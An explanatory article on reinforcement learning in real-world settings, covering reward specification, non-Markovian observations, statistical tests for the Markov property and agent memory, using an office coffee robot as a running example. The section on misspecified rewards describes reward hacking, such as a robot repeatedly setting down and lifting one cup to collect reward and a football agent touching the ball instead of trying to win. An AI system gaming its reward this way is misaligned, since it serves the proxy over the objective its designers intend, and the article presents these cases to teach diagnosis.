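# Reward specification and non-Markovian environments in real-world reinforcement learning

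## States, rewards and the Markov property

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, without being shown the right ones. After the program acts, it receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour actions that bring more reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes uses that include playing Go, choosing offers on a bank's website and steering a simulated glider through rising air.

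The program's input must contain the information the program needs to choose well. If the current input does not show something important that happened earlier, engineers call the environment non-Markovian. The reward must represent what the designers want, and writing such a reward is called reward specification. Both requirements are hard to meet outside games and simulators.

### A robot that carries coffee

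Suppose a small robot carries coffee in an office. It drives between one coffee machine and a dozen desks, and it sees through a single forward-facing camera. People order by holding up an empty mug as the robot passes. Once a second it picks one of four actions: drive forward, turn left, turn right, or use its gripper. Using the gripper fills a cup at the machine, and picks up or sets down a cup at a desk. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it brings a cup to someone who ordered one, and 0 at every other step.

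The agent is the program that picks the actions, and the environment is everything else. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats even a robot's own motors, sensors and reward calculation as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will.

At each step, the observation is one camera image. The history is the full sequence of images and actions so far. A state is a description of the situation that, together with the next action, is enough to predict what follows. The robot's state would include its position, speed, battery charge, the cup in the gripper and the list of people still waiting. One image shows little of this. Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that two identical camera frames can hide different velocities, so the same action can lead to different next frames. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives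 the example of a door that looks like other doors in the building, where each location may call for a different action.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that follow from step t onwards. The sum is the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, it keeps the sum finite even if the task never ends, and it makes early rewards count for more than later ones. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 shrinks to 0.86 over fifteen steps and to 0.84 over seventeen, so the shorter route to the desk gives a higher return. With γ = 1, a detour does not reduce the total as long as the coffee eventually arrives, and with γ = 0, only the very next reward counts.

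As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so its horizon in seconds depends on how often it acts. If the robot made ten choices a second with γ = 0.95, its horizon would be two seconds, and a delivery one minute away would count for less than a trillionth of a delivery now. So γ is part of the specification, and designers have to choose it to suit the length of the real task.

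The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

### The Markov property

A state has the Markov property when the following holds for every possible past:

Pr(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

The equation means that someone who knows the present state and action can predict the next state and reward as well as someone who also knows everything that came before. The distinction between predicting the state and predicting the reward will matter below.

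A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem with this property. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state and reward given the present state and action, and a discount factor. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot, similar to the coffee robot, that collects empty soda cans. Its state is only the battery level, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs out during a search. When the robot searches on a low battery, the battery lasts through the search with a fixed probability β.

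The model depends on β being fixed. With a real battery, the probability would also depend on how long the robot had been searching since its last charge. "Low" would then no longer be a Markov state, although a finer charge reading might be. Whether the same office satisfies the equation therefore depends on how we describe its state, which is why the chapter calls the Markov property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state".

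An observation can show the whole environment and still not be a Markov state. Go players see every stone, but Sutton and Barto note that the board position is not a Markov state because the rules forbid repeating earlier positions and one player receives compensation points for not moving first. AlphaGo Zero therefore took as input the current position, the previous seven positions and the colour to move.

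When the agent cannot see the state, the standard model is the partially observable MDP (POMDP). The environment still has a state with the Markov property, but the agent receives only observations that depend on it, often with noise. In principle the agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the best decision. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", so practical agents use a summary that takes less computation, called the agent state. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) defines it as a summary that the agent updates at each step using its last action and new observation. For the coffee robot, the agent state might be the last four images plus a list of open orders.

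### What Q-learning takes for granted

Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for the best possible policy and corrects it after every step. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a small step size. The bracket compares the old estimate with a fresh one: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If the old estimate is 0.50, the reward 0, the best next value 0.80, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the fresh estimate is 0.792 and the new entry becomes 0.529. In an MDP with a table entry for every pair, as Sutton and Barto report, the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps updating all pairs and the step sizes meet standard conditions. The weak point is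 the term Q(s′, a′). One number, filed under s′, stands in for the entire future. If two different pasts lead to the same s′ but to different futures, that number becomes an average over the two, weighted by how often the robot happened to arrive by each path. It is then right for neither, and it drifts whenever the robot's behaviour changes.

### Two places where the past can matter

Either half of the Markov equation can fail while the other holds. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) has a grid world in which only the reward is non-Markov. The agent must visit a coffee machine and then the office. Its moves are deterministic, so its current position and action determine its next position. From cell (4, 6), it can step left to the machine, step back, and go down two cells to the office for a reward of 1. If it goes straight down instead, it enters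 the same office cell by the same last move but earns 0.

Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. The robot's state records only current requests and deliveries. Depending on how often people order and the penalty for making a cup, the robot may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, regardless of whether anyone asked.

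For example, suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of −0.3 for each cup it makes and still gets 1 for each delivered order. We count each visit to the machine separately. The camera shows the machine but gives no information about orders.

| Share of visits with an open order | Always make a cup | Never make a cup | Make a cup only for an open order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.10 | 0 | 0.14 |
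| 60% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.42 |

*Average reward per visit to the machine.*

A robot without memory can choose only between the first two policies, so it will do nothing in the quiet office and flood the busy one. If it remembers whether an order is open, it can follow the policy in the last column.

The dynamics can violate the Markov property even when the reward rule does not. Suppose the robot instead receives a reward of 1 whenever someone takes a cup from its gripper. This rule needs no memory, because the images before and after show whether the cup has gone. But one customer takes a cup nine times in ten if she has had no coffee for two hours, and one time in ten otherwise, and her face looks the same in both cases. The next image therefore depends on past events that the current image does not show. How recently she had coffee also changes the expected reward, but only through its effect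 on the next image.

The two failures call for different repairs. A designer who wrote the reward knows which past events it refers to, and the robot can track them exactly. Gaon and Brafman observe that for a broad class of such rewards, the missing variables change deterministically with what the agent does and sees. Reward machines are small automata that use this fact to track these variables. No one specified the customer's habits, so the robot has to infer them from data, and the engineers may not know that they exist. Gaon and Brafman say that adding information to the state can make a non-Markovian reward Markov except in pathological cases, but in practice someone still has to find out what to add.

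*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that in practice tasks with non-Markovian rewards are more the norm than the exception. This is an impression rather than a count, but examples are easy to find. Gaon and Brafman describe a reward for serving food only if the diner's hands were washed and have stayed clean since. Murphy gives the example of an instruction in the video game Minecraft to shear a sheep for its wool, which is hard to verify from a single moment of play. Such cases matter because many reinforcement learning algorithms need a Markov reward to guarantee an optimal result, as Hyde and Santos note in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024).

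### Two jobs for one number

So far the reward has served only to state the task. In practice designers also use it to guide learning, and these two purposes conflict.

A reward of 1 per delivered order specifies the coffee task well, but an untrained robot learns almost nothing from it. If a delivery takes twelve correct choices in a row, each from four options, a robot acting at random succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. Until then, every reward is 0 and no action looks better than any other. Designers call such a reward sparse, and the usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards for intermediate steps such as approaching the machine.

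*Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against this, saying that the reward should specify what the designers want and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Murphy does not reject guidance altogether, since some forms of it provably leave the best policy unchanged. A useful test for any term in a reward is whether the designers would keep it for a robot that had already mastered the job. They would probably keep a penalty for spilling and drop the bonus for approaching the machine.

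### When the reward is wrong

The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the formula used in its place during training. Reward misspecification is a fault in that formula, a mismatch between it and the true objective. Reward hacking is behavior by a policy that raises the proxy reward while serving the true objective worse. Murphy treats hacking as a result of misspecification and does not separate the terms, but anyone diagnosing a fault in a running system needs both.

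Suppose the designers want people to get the coffee they ordered, but write a reward of 1 for every cup the robot sets down on a desk. The reward is misspecified even before the robot moves, though this may do no harm for months. In a simulator where every desk always has an open order and cups stay where they are put, the robot will still learn to serve people well.

If the same robot keeps learning in a real office, where it can pick a cup up again, it can earn a reward of 300 in ten minutes by setting down and lifting one cup every two seconds. Doing the task as intended might earn 5 in that time. A robot that settles into this loop is hacking its reward.

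The robot without memory, which never made coffee in the quiet office, had neither problem. Its reward was correct, but its policy earned less of it than a better-informed policy would have. The training curve helps to distinguish the cases, because it looks successful when a robot is hacking its reward, whereas missing memory tends to keep the return too low. An engineer who confuses them will rewrite a correct reward, or add memory to a robot that will use it to exploit a faulty reward more efficiently.

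This suggests that a team should first test whether the observations suffice, and add memory where they do not. It should then check that a reward can express the task before writing that reward or learning it from people. After training, it should test the policy against the true objective and use the results to make the case that others can trust the system.

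## Testing whether the observations are enough

Before running any statistical test, a team can check for common ways that observations fall short. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators. Three of them relate to the Markov property: the agent cannot observe everything that matters, signals and commands arrive late, and the agent must choose its actions at the pace of the system it controls. Some of the others, such as safety limits and scarce data, have little to do with it.

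The list puts hidden variables and changing environments under one heading because an agent often cannot tell them apart. As a pump wears, the same command moves less water each month. If no sensor measures the wear, the plant seems to follow new rules. An engineer who could see the wear would conclude that only the state had changed.

A follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), gave formal definitions and test environments for every challenge except explainability. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) found that most other benchmarks still tend to use idealised environments that are fully observable and do not change. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will work on a real system.

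### Common causes

The simplest cause of insufficient observations is a variable that no sensor measures. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent et al., 2026) describes a learned controller that ran the heating network of a research factory for three days. Each heat store in the network has three temperature sensors. Warm and cool layers form inside the store, so three readings cannot accurately determine how much heat it holds. Two stores with identical readings may run cold at different times.

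Delays hide information too. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, defines an observation delay as receiving what the sensors recorded some time ago, and an action delay as executing the command from several steps earlier. Suppose the coffee robot chooses one command per second and its wheels respond two seconds late. Two earlier commands are then always waiting to be executed, and the next image depends on them. If nothing else is missing, adding those two commands to the input fully fixes the problem.

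Large neural networks also cause delays, because the robot keeps moving while the network computes. Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act While Waiting*, studied this on a two-armed robot that plugged in a connector, put a shoe in a bag and positioned a bag. They gave the learning algorithm two extra inputs: the actions the robot was already committed to, and a fresh observation taken partway through the computation. Success rose from about 40% to nearly 100% within 100 to 125 training episodes. Without these inputs, the same learning method struggled to reach 80% on two of the tasks in that time. Adding only the committed actions worked about as well as adding both inputs on two tasks, but not on bag positioning. The committed actions help predict the robot's own motion, but only a newer observation can show an outside disturbance.

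Sensor noise does more harm when its errors persist. Averaging a few readings removes much of the noise if each error is independent of the last, but no amount of averaging removes a constant offset. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a 35 kg humanoid robot to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance. On the real robot, the position estimate drifted and held offsets. A policy trained with independent, zero-mean noise relied on the estimate, so the robot moved sideways in response to the error and fell. A policy trained with drifting errors relied less on the estimate, and the robot completed its first sustained performance without a safety rope. The result comes from one robot and one dance, but the comparison changed only the noise model.

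The same kind of error occurs in medicine. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) explains that a glucose sensor can read falsely low while a sleeping patient lies on it. Automatic controllers often treat the drop as real and give less insulin, so the patient's actual glucose rises.

Wear and drift change how the system responds to a command. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) flew a racing drone at up to 21 metres per second with a policy that worked from camera images. The motors' top speed falls as the battery drains, and collisions with gates can change the camera angle. The policy estimates both during flight and adjusts its path as the battery weakens. This works because a few seconds of flight contain evidence of the battery's condition. Any short stretch of data contains much less evidence of the slow loss of efficiency that Lademann and colleagues expect in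 heating equipment, and they warn that this loss may require retraining.

Other agents that learn are harder to handle. If the office has a second coffee robot and both robots are still learning, the chance that the second will reach a waiting customer before the first depends on the second robot's current policy. That policy changes with training and may also change in response to what the first robot does. Last month's logs then reflect a policy the second robot no longer follows, and adding more old logs can make predictions worse.

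People also adapt to the system. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a recommender system cannot observe its users' mental state, and a recommendation's outcome may take weeks to appear. In the office, people whom the robot has often ignored may stop holding up their mugs. The camera then shows little demand, although everyone still wants coffee. The missing information is the robot's own earlier behavior. Logs from before the robot arrived do not contain this effect.

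### Checking whether the past still helps

Going through possible causes works only if someone thinks of the right one, but a statistical test can be run on recorded data alone. If the observations have the Markov property, earlier observations and actions should not improve a prediction of what comes next once the current observation and action are known. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

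Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turned this idea into a procedure called Forward-Backward Learning:

1. Record at least two separate runs, with the observation, action and reward at every step. Include the reward in the next observation, so that the test covers rewards as well as dynamics.
2. Train a forward model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. Train a backward model to predict the previous observation and action from the current ones. Fit both on some of the runs and apply them to the rest.
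3. At each step, multiply the forward model's error by the backward model's error, and average the products.
4. If the average is further from zero than chance would explain, reject the Markov property.
5. Add one more past step to the observation and repeat, until the test stops rejecting.

The forward error is the part of the future that the present does not predict, and the backward error is the part of the past that the present does not account for. In a Markov process the two errors are unrelated, so their product averages to zero. The average differs from zero if unusual pasts tend to precede unusual futures.

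The actual test compares more than the measurements themselves. Write Xₜ for the observation Sₜ together with the action Aₜ. The test computes the average of

[exp(iμ·Sₜ₊q₊₁) − φ(μ | Xₜ₊q)] × [exp(iν·Xₜ₋₁) − ψ(ν | Xₜ)]

where φ and ψ are the forward and backward predictions. The exponentials turn the measurements into waves with randomly chosen frequencies μ and ν. With enough frequencies, the test can detect a past that changes only the spread of the next observation and leaves its mean alone. The number q lets it look for effects that appear several steps later. Shi and colleagues used 100 random pairs of frequencies and values of q up to 8, and compared the largest average with a threshold from simulation. If the process is Markov, the expected average is zero as long as either model is correct, which reduces false alarms from imperfect models.

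They applied the procedure to data from six patients with type 1 diabetes, whom an earlier project had followed for eight weeks. Each step was one hour. The observation was average blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the amount of insulin. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the process is Markov. For windows of one, two, three and four hours, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. With a threshold of 0.01, the test rejected the Markov property for the first three windows but not for the four-hour window.

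To check the choice, Shi and colleagues learned policies from three patients' data at a time, using windows of one to ten hours, and estimated the policies' values from the other three patients' data. No patient was treated using these policies. The four-hour window had the best estimated value, at −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. Most of that gain came from adding the second hour, which raised the value to −57.5, and an eight-hour window was almost as good as four. The results are therefore strong evidence against a one-hour window but much weaker evidence for exactly four hours.

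The test can also stop rejecting too early. It becomes less sensitive as the window grows, because each added step gives the models more inputs to learn from the same data. In simulations with a true window of four hours, its power rose as the number of patients increased from 10 to 20, and the real data had only six patients. When the test stops rejecting, the window may be long enough, or there may be too little data to show that it is too short. A team can check by repeating the procedure on half of its data. If the selected window shrinks, a lack of data is probably limiting the result.

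The theory also assumes that a fixed policy chose the actions using only the current observation. If the observation covers only the past hour, a patient who chooses an insulin dose based on a lunch eaten before then violates this assumption. A robot that was still learning while it recorded the logs also violates it, because its policy was changing. Collecting test data with a frozen policy is safer.

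### A score for the size of the violation

Forward-Backward Learning is a yes-or-no test. An engineer choosing between two sensors also wants to know how much information is missing from the observations. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1 to measure this.

The computation has two stages. First, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Subtracting the prediction from what actually happened leaves a residual. Then two linear models try to predict the residuals. One uses only the current observation and action, and the other also uses the two preceding pairs. Both learn from the first 70% of the data, and the score compares their mean squared errors on the remaining 30%:

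MVS = (MSE_present − MSE_history) / MSE_present

Negative values count as zero. If the observation has several components, the score is the average over all of them.

For example, suppose the coffee robot observes only its position in a corridor. It moves 40 cm per step when its battery is full and 20 cm when the battery is low. The forest's inputs don't include the battery level, so it predicts 30 cm every time and is wrong by 10 cm. The history model also uses the previous position, which shows how far the robot moved in the last step, so it can correct much of the error.

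| Test step | Residual (cm) | Predicted from the present | Predicted with history | Squared error, present | Squared error, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full battery | +10 | 0 | +6 | 100 | 16 |
| 2, full battery | +10 | 0 | +8 | 100 | 4 |
| 3, low battery | −10 | 0 | −6 | 100 | 16 |
| 4, low battery | −10 | 0 | −4 | 100 | 36 |

The mean squared errors are 100 and 18, so the score is (100 − 18)/100 = 0.82. If the robot had a battery gauge, the forest could predict each step correctly, history would add almost nothing, and the score would be close to 0.

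Mysore tested the score on six simulated control tasks with up to three learning algorithms each, which gave 16 pairs of task and algorithm. To create violations of known strength, he added noise that carried over from one step to the next:

zₜ = αzₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ε is fresh random noise, and α sets how much of the previous error remains. Testing 16 pairs at six values of α, with ten repetitions each, took 960 runs. The score should rise with α, but it rose in 7 pairs, fell in 8 and showed no clear trend in one.

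The first stage causes the reversal. A trained policy often repeats nearly the same motion, so a reading that departs from the usual path reveals the current noise. The forest can learn that such departures persist and include them in its prediction. When the correlation is stronger, the forest removes more of it, leaving less for the history model to detect.

Mysore expects this mainly where observations contain few numbers. The results partly fit that expectation. The Pendulum task, with three numbers, gave a reversed signal for every algorithm, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17, gave the strongest correct signals. But CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has only four numbers and gave the correct signal, while Walker2d has 17 and gave a reversed signal with one of its three algorithms. A team therefore cannot trust a low score just because its system has many sensors. The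 team can test the score by adding artificial noise of increasing strength to its own logs and checking that the score rises.

The score also depends on the policy that collects the data. When Mysore hid both velocities from the CartPole agent, data from a trained policy gave a score of 0.42, but data from a random policy gave 0.002. With all four measurements visible, both scores were zero. Testing a new robot with random movements before training could therefore miss a serious fault.

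The score's design keeps it from detecting some violations. It uses only two earlier steps, so it would miss the effect of a customer's coffee from two hours ago. It is also based on predicting observations, not rewards. In the grid world where the agent must visit the coffee machine before the office, the next position is perfectly predictable, so the score would be zero even though the reward depends on the past. Predicting the reward as well would help in that case, if a linear model can represent that dependence.

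### Comparing two estimates of the same value

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, base their test on value estimates instead of predicted observations. An agent can estimate how much reward will follow an observation in two ways. It can average the total returns from completed episodes, which requires no Markov assumption. Or it can add the next reward to its estimate for the next observation, as Q-learning does, which works only if that observation contains everything relevant. Setting the parameter λ to 1 gives the first method, setting it to 0 gives the second, and values in between blend the two.

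In a Markov environment, all values of λ lead to the same answer for a given policy. The λ-discrepancy measures how far two of them differ:

Λ = √( average of [Q^λ₁(o, a) − Q^λ₂(o, a)]² )

The average runs over the observations o and actions a that the agent encounters.

Allen and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. The agent starts on a blue or a red square, with equal probability, and moves along a corridor of identical squares to a junction. The starting colour shows which way to turn, but the agent can no longer see it at the junction. Suppose that up is correct after blue and down after red, that a correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong turn earns 0, and that there is no discounting. Suppose also that the agent has no memory and goes up two times in three.

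Averaging whole returns gives blue a value of 2/3 and red a value of 1/3. The one-step method assigns the junction a value of 1/2, since the junction looks the same after either colour, and then passes that value back along the corridor to both starting squares. The two methods' estimates differ by 1/6 for each starting square, although neither method used the hidden part of the state.

If the agent went up exactly half the time, both methods would give 1/2 everywhere and there would be no discrepancy. But Allen and colleagues proved that if any policy produces a discrepancy in an environment, almost every policy does, so a team that finds none should change the policy slightly and measure again.

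In some environments, no policy produces a discrepancy. In the Parity Check example, the agent sees two colours in turn and then chooses up or down. Up is correct if the colours belong to the same family, such as red and pink. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so every observation has an expected return of zero by either method. A linear history model would also miss this, because only the combination of colours matters. Adding one bit of memory with randomly chosen rules almost always made the discrepancy appear.

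The λ-discrepancy has an advantage over prediction tests when the past affects observations but not rewards. If the office lights flicker in a repeating pattern, a prediction test may detect the pattern and lead the designer to add memory, even though the pattern doesn't affect coffee delivery. The two value estimates would still match in that case, but would differ in the grid world with the coffee machine, where the reward depends on the past.

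The theory applies only after both estimates have converged. While neural networks are still training, their estimates can differ for many other reasons, and the method doesn't specify how large a difference is too large. One reasonable baseline is the difference between two networks trained with the same λ from different random starting weights. A discrepancy no larger than that is probably training error.

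### When no window is long enough

Sometimes the tests keep rejecting the Markov property however many past steps the team adds. Shi and colleagues recommend setting a maximum window in advance and treating the system as a POMDP if the test rejects every window up to that maximum. They tested this on a well-known puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent can listen or open a door. Each time it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100.

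Opening a door yields a positive reward on average only if the agent is more than 91% sure that the door is safe. If the agent has heard the tiger on the left two more times than on the right, it can be 84% sure that the right door is safe, and a lead of three makes it 93% sure. A window of two steps therefore never contains enough evidence to open a door. A longer window helps, but it still discards older sounds that are just as informative as recent ones. Instead of storing every sound, the agent can keep a running count of left minus right, which contains everything it needs to know about the tiger's position.

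That count is a simple version of the belief introduced earlier, the agent's probability for each possible state. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same approach for chemical plants in which temperatures or concentrations are noisy or unmeasured. If the controller acts on its belief, the Markov property holds again. Computing the belief requires a model of the plant's behavior and its sensor errors. Without one, the agent has to learn what to remember, for example with a recurrent neural network.

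A team should first look for a simpler fix. To track whether a customer drank coffee within the last two hours, a window of past observations would need to store 7,200 images at one per second, while a timer for each desk would store one number. Similarly, reading a battery gauge is better than inferring the charge from the robot's speed. Where the missing variable cannot be measured or inferred, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe training the agent across many variations of the environment, or optimising for the worst case within a chosen range. Both methods make the agent's performance depend less on the variable, but policies trained for the worst case can be overly cautious.

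### Why a low return is not a diagnosis

Mysore notes that an agent with inadequate observations can have the same learning curve as one that rarely finds a reward or whose network fits the values poorly. Bad performance after training therefore isn't enough reason to add memory.

In the factory heating network, for example, the learned controller beat the existing rule-based one in simulation, with a total reward of −1,345 against −1,839 over 90 days. During three days in the real factory, it did worse than the rule-based controller, with −297 against −95. Its temperatures fell short of the target by 3.5 degrees on the study's measure, compared with 1.1 for the rule-based controller. The starting conditions differed between the real trials, so the totals are not strictly comparable.

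The controller could not measure the stored heat, but it had the same sensors in simulation, where it did well. Missing measurements could therefore explain the reversal only if the real heat stores behaved differently from the simulated ones. Lademann and colleagues conclude that the simulator did not match the plant closely enough. They also found that the controller kept switching the storage between charging and discharging and did not exploit changes in electricity prices. They attribute this mainly to three linked causes, of which only the first is a fault in the observations: the controller had no forecasts, the reward did too little to encourage long-term savings, and the discount factor gave too little weight to the future.

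To separate such causes, a team can change the observations and keep everything else fixed. In the CartPole experiment with hidden velocities, Mysore trained one policy on the current observation and another on the current observation plus the two before it. The first scored 43 and the second scored 500, which matched the score with all the measurements visible. In a simulator, a team can also give the agent the true value of each suspected variable in turn. If the return rises sharply, the agent needs that variable or some way to infer it. If the return stays low even with the full state, more memory will not help, and the team should look at the reward or the learning algorithm.

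## Giving the agent enough memory

An agent that cannot see the whole state can compensate by keeping a record of the past. Every kind of record requires more computation or training data, or reduces reliability, so a team should first know how much performance the agent loses by forgetting. A two-door version of the coffee task is small enough to calculate that loss exactly.

### What forgetting costs

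Suppose one customer always wants coffee and waits at door A or door B. Between trips she switches doors with probability 0.9. On each trip the robot picks a door, gets a reward of 1 if she is there and 0 otherwise, and drives back to the coffee machine, where it can see neither door. The discount factor is 0.9.

Without memory, every trip looks the same to the robot. The customer spends half her time at each door, so either choice earns an average of 0.5 per trip and has a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A robot that remembers where she was last time goes to the other door and finds her nine times in ten, which gives a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. It has to store both the door it tried and the reward, since a reward of 0 at A means she was at B. Remembering earlier trips wouldn't help, because the last trip reveals where she was, so no agent can expect more than 9.

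Q-learning will run on the version without memory and show no sign of trouble. Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, proved that it converges even when the agent state lacks the Markov property. Their proof assumes that the exploration policy stays fixed, that every action keeps occurring in every agent state, and that the long-run statistics of the process are steady. Writing z for the agent state, the estimates settle at the solution of

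Q(z, a) = r̄(z, a) + γ Σ_z′ q(z′ | z, a) maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)

where r̄ is the average reward after taking action a in agent state z, and q(z′ | z, a) is how often z′ comes next. These are the equations of an ordinary MDP in which each agent state behaves like the average of all the pasts that lead to it. In the two-door problem there is only one agent state and r̄ is 0.5 for both doors, which gives the value of 5. A learning curve that has levelled off therefore shows that the estimates have settled, but they may have settled on the wrong problem.

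Chandak and colleagues also bounded the error. For any history, one can predict the next observation from the full history or from the agent state and action alone. The total variation distance between the two predictions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Let ε be the largest such distance over all histories. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned values differ from those of the best policy with full memory by at most

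ε/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a wrong prediction about what comes next can cause a loss as large as the total discounted future reward, and the other because such mistakes can recur at every step.

In the example, we count the result of a trip as part of the next observation. The full history gives a 90% chance of finding the customer at the better door, and the agent state gives 50%, so ε is 0.4 and the bound is 40. The bound is uninformative here because no policy can earn more than 10. After each trip the robot could know the customer's position whatever the result was, so a worse prediction lowers only its immediate reward, by an average of 0.4 per trip. The real gap is therefore 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.

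Because values never exceed 1/(1 − γ), the bound is informative only when ε is below 1 − γ. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the possible range, ε must be no more than 0.01 when γ is 0.9, and no more than 0.001 when γ is 0.99. A customer who changed door with probability 0.51 would give an ε of 0.01, but remembering her would raise the value only from 5 to 5.1. The bound can show that an almost sufficient agent state is safe, but not how much harm a poor one does. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) adds that a worst case over all histories is too strict for POMDPs, where one can often guarantee a small error on average but not for every history.

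They also give an example in which forgetting does little harm. A hidden disturbance breaks a machine and ruins any repair attempted while it lasts. The disturbance persists from one step to the next with probability 0.6. A repair costs 1, each step with a broken machine costs 1.5, and the discount factor is 0.7. Q-learning given only the machine's present condition learned to repair it whenever it was broken, at a total discounted cost of about 1.66. When the agent state also included the previous condition, Q-learning learned to wait until the machine had been broken for two steps in a row, because a fresh breakdown means that the disturbance is probably still there. This lowered the cost by 4%, to about 1.59.

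### When the learned values mislead

Forgetting can do far more damage than in these examples. Suppose the customer stays at her door until the robot serves her and then moves to the other one, and that a trip to the wrong door now costs 1. This is the structure of an example by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

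| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| See the customer and go to her door | 10 |
| Alternate between the doors | 8 at worst |
| Pick a door at random each time | 0 |
| Always go to the same door | −8 at best |

Multiplying the rewards by any factor multiplies the gaps by the same factor, so Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce the agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount. Among the policies in the table without memory, a random one beats every fixed one, which cannot happen in an MDP. Alternating between the doors does much better than either, but the robot has to remember which door it tried last.

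Q-learning can badly misestimate values on this problem. Suppose the robot tries door A on 90% of its trips while exploring. It soon serves the customer whenever she is at A, so she spends 90% of her time at B. Door A then earns −0.8 on average and door B earns 0.8, and Q-learning values B at 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. But a robot that follows this estimate and always goes to B will serve her at most once and earn −8 at best. If it had explored mostly at B, it would have learned to always go to A.

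*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) stresses that the exploration policy can affect the learned values because the agent state is not sufficient. A team should therefore judge the learned policy by running it and measuring the return, not by its Q-values.

Searching directly for a good policy without memory is possible but hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that finding the best fixed one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. It also reports that sarsa(λ), which relies more than Q-learning on the rewards actually received, often does well. Actor-critic methods, which train a policy directly alongside an estimate of its value, can find the random policy in the table. Q-learning cannot, because it always ends with one preferred action per agent state.

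### Stacks, beliefs and networks

Adding memory means choosing a rule that updates the agent state after each step:

Zₜ₊₁ = f(Zₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁)

Here Zₜ is the agent state, Aₜ the action and Oₜ₊₁ the new observation. If the designers wrote the rule that makes the past matter, a reward machine can supply f exactly. Otherwise the main options are to store recent observations, compute a belief, or train a network.

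The simplest choice is to store the last few observations and actions, which engineers call frame stacking. It needs no model or training of its own, and anyone can inspect what it holds. Kara and Yüksel describe it as enough when two observers who start with different beliefs about the hidden state end up with nearly the same belief after watching the same few steps. Control theorists call this property filter stability. When it holds, earlier history hardly matters, and the policy learned from the stack is close to the best possible. A robot's velocity is an easy case, since two or three images reveal it regardless of what came earlier.

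The number of possible values of a stack grows quickly with its length. With only 10 possible observations and 4 actions, a stack of four observations and the three actions between them has 640,000 possible values, and a table-based learner has to visit each of them many times.

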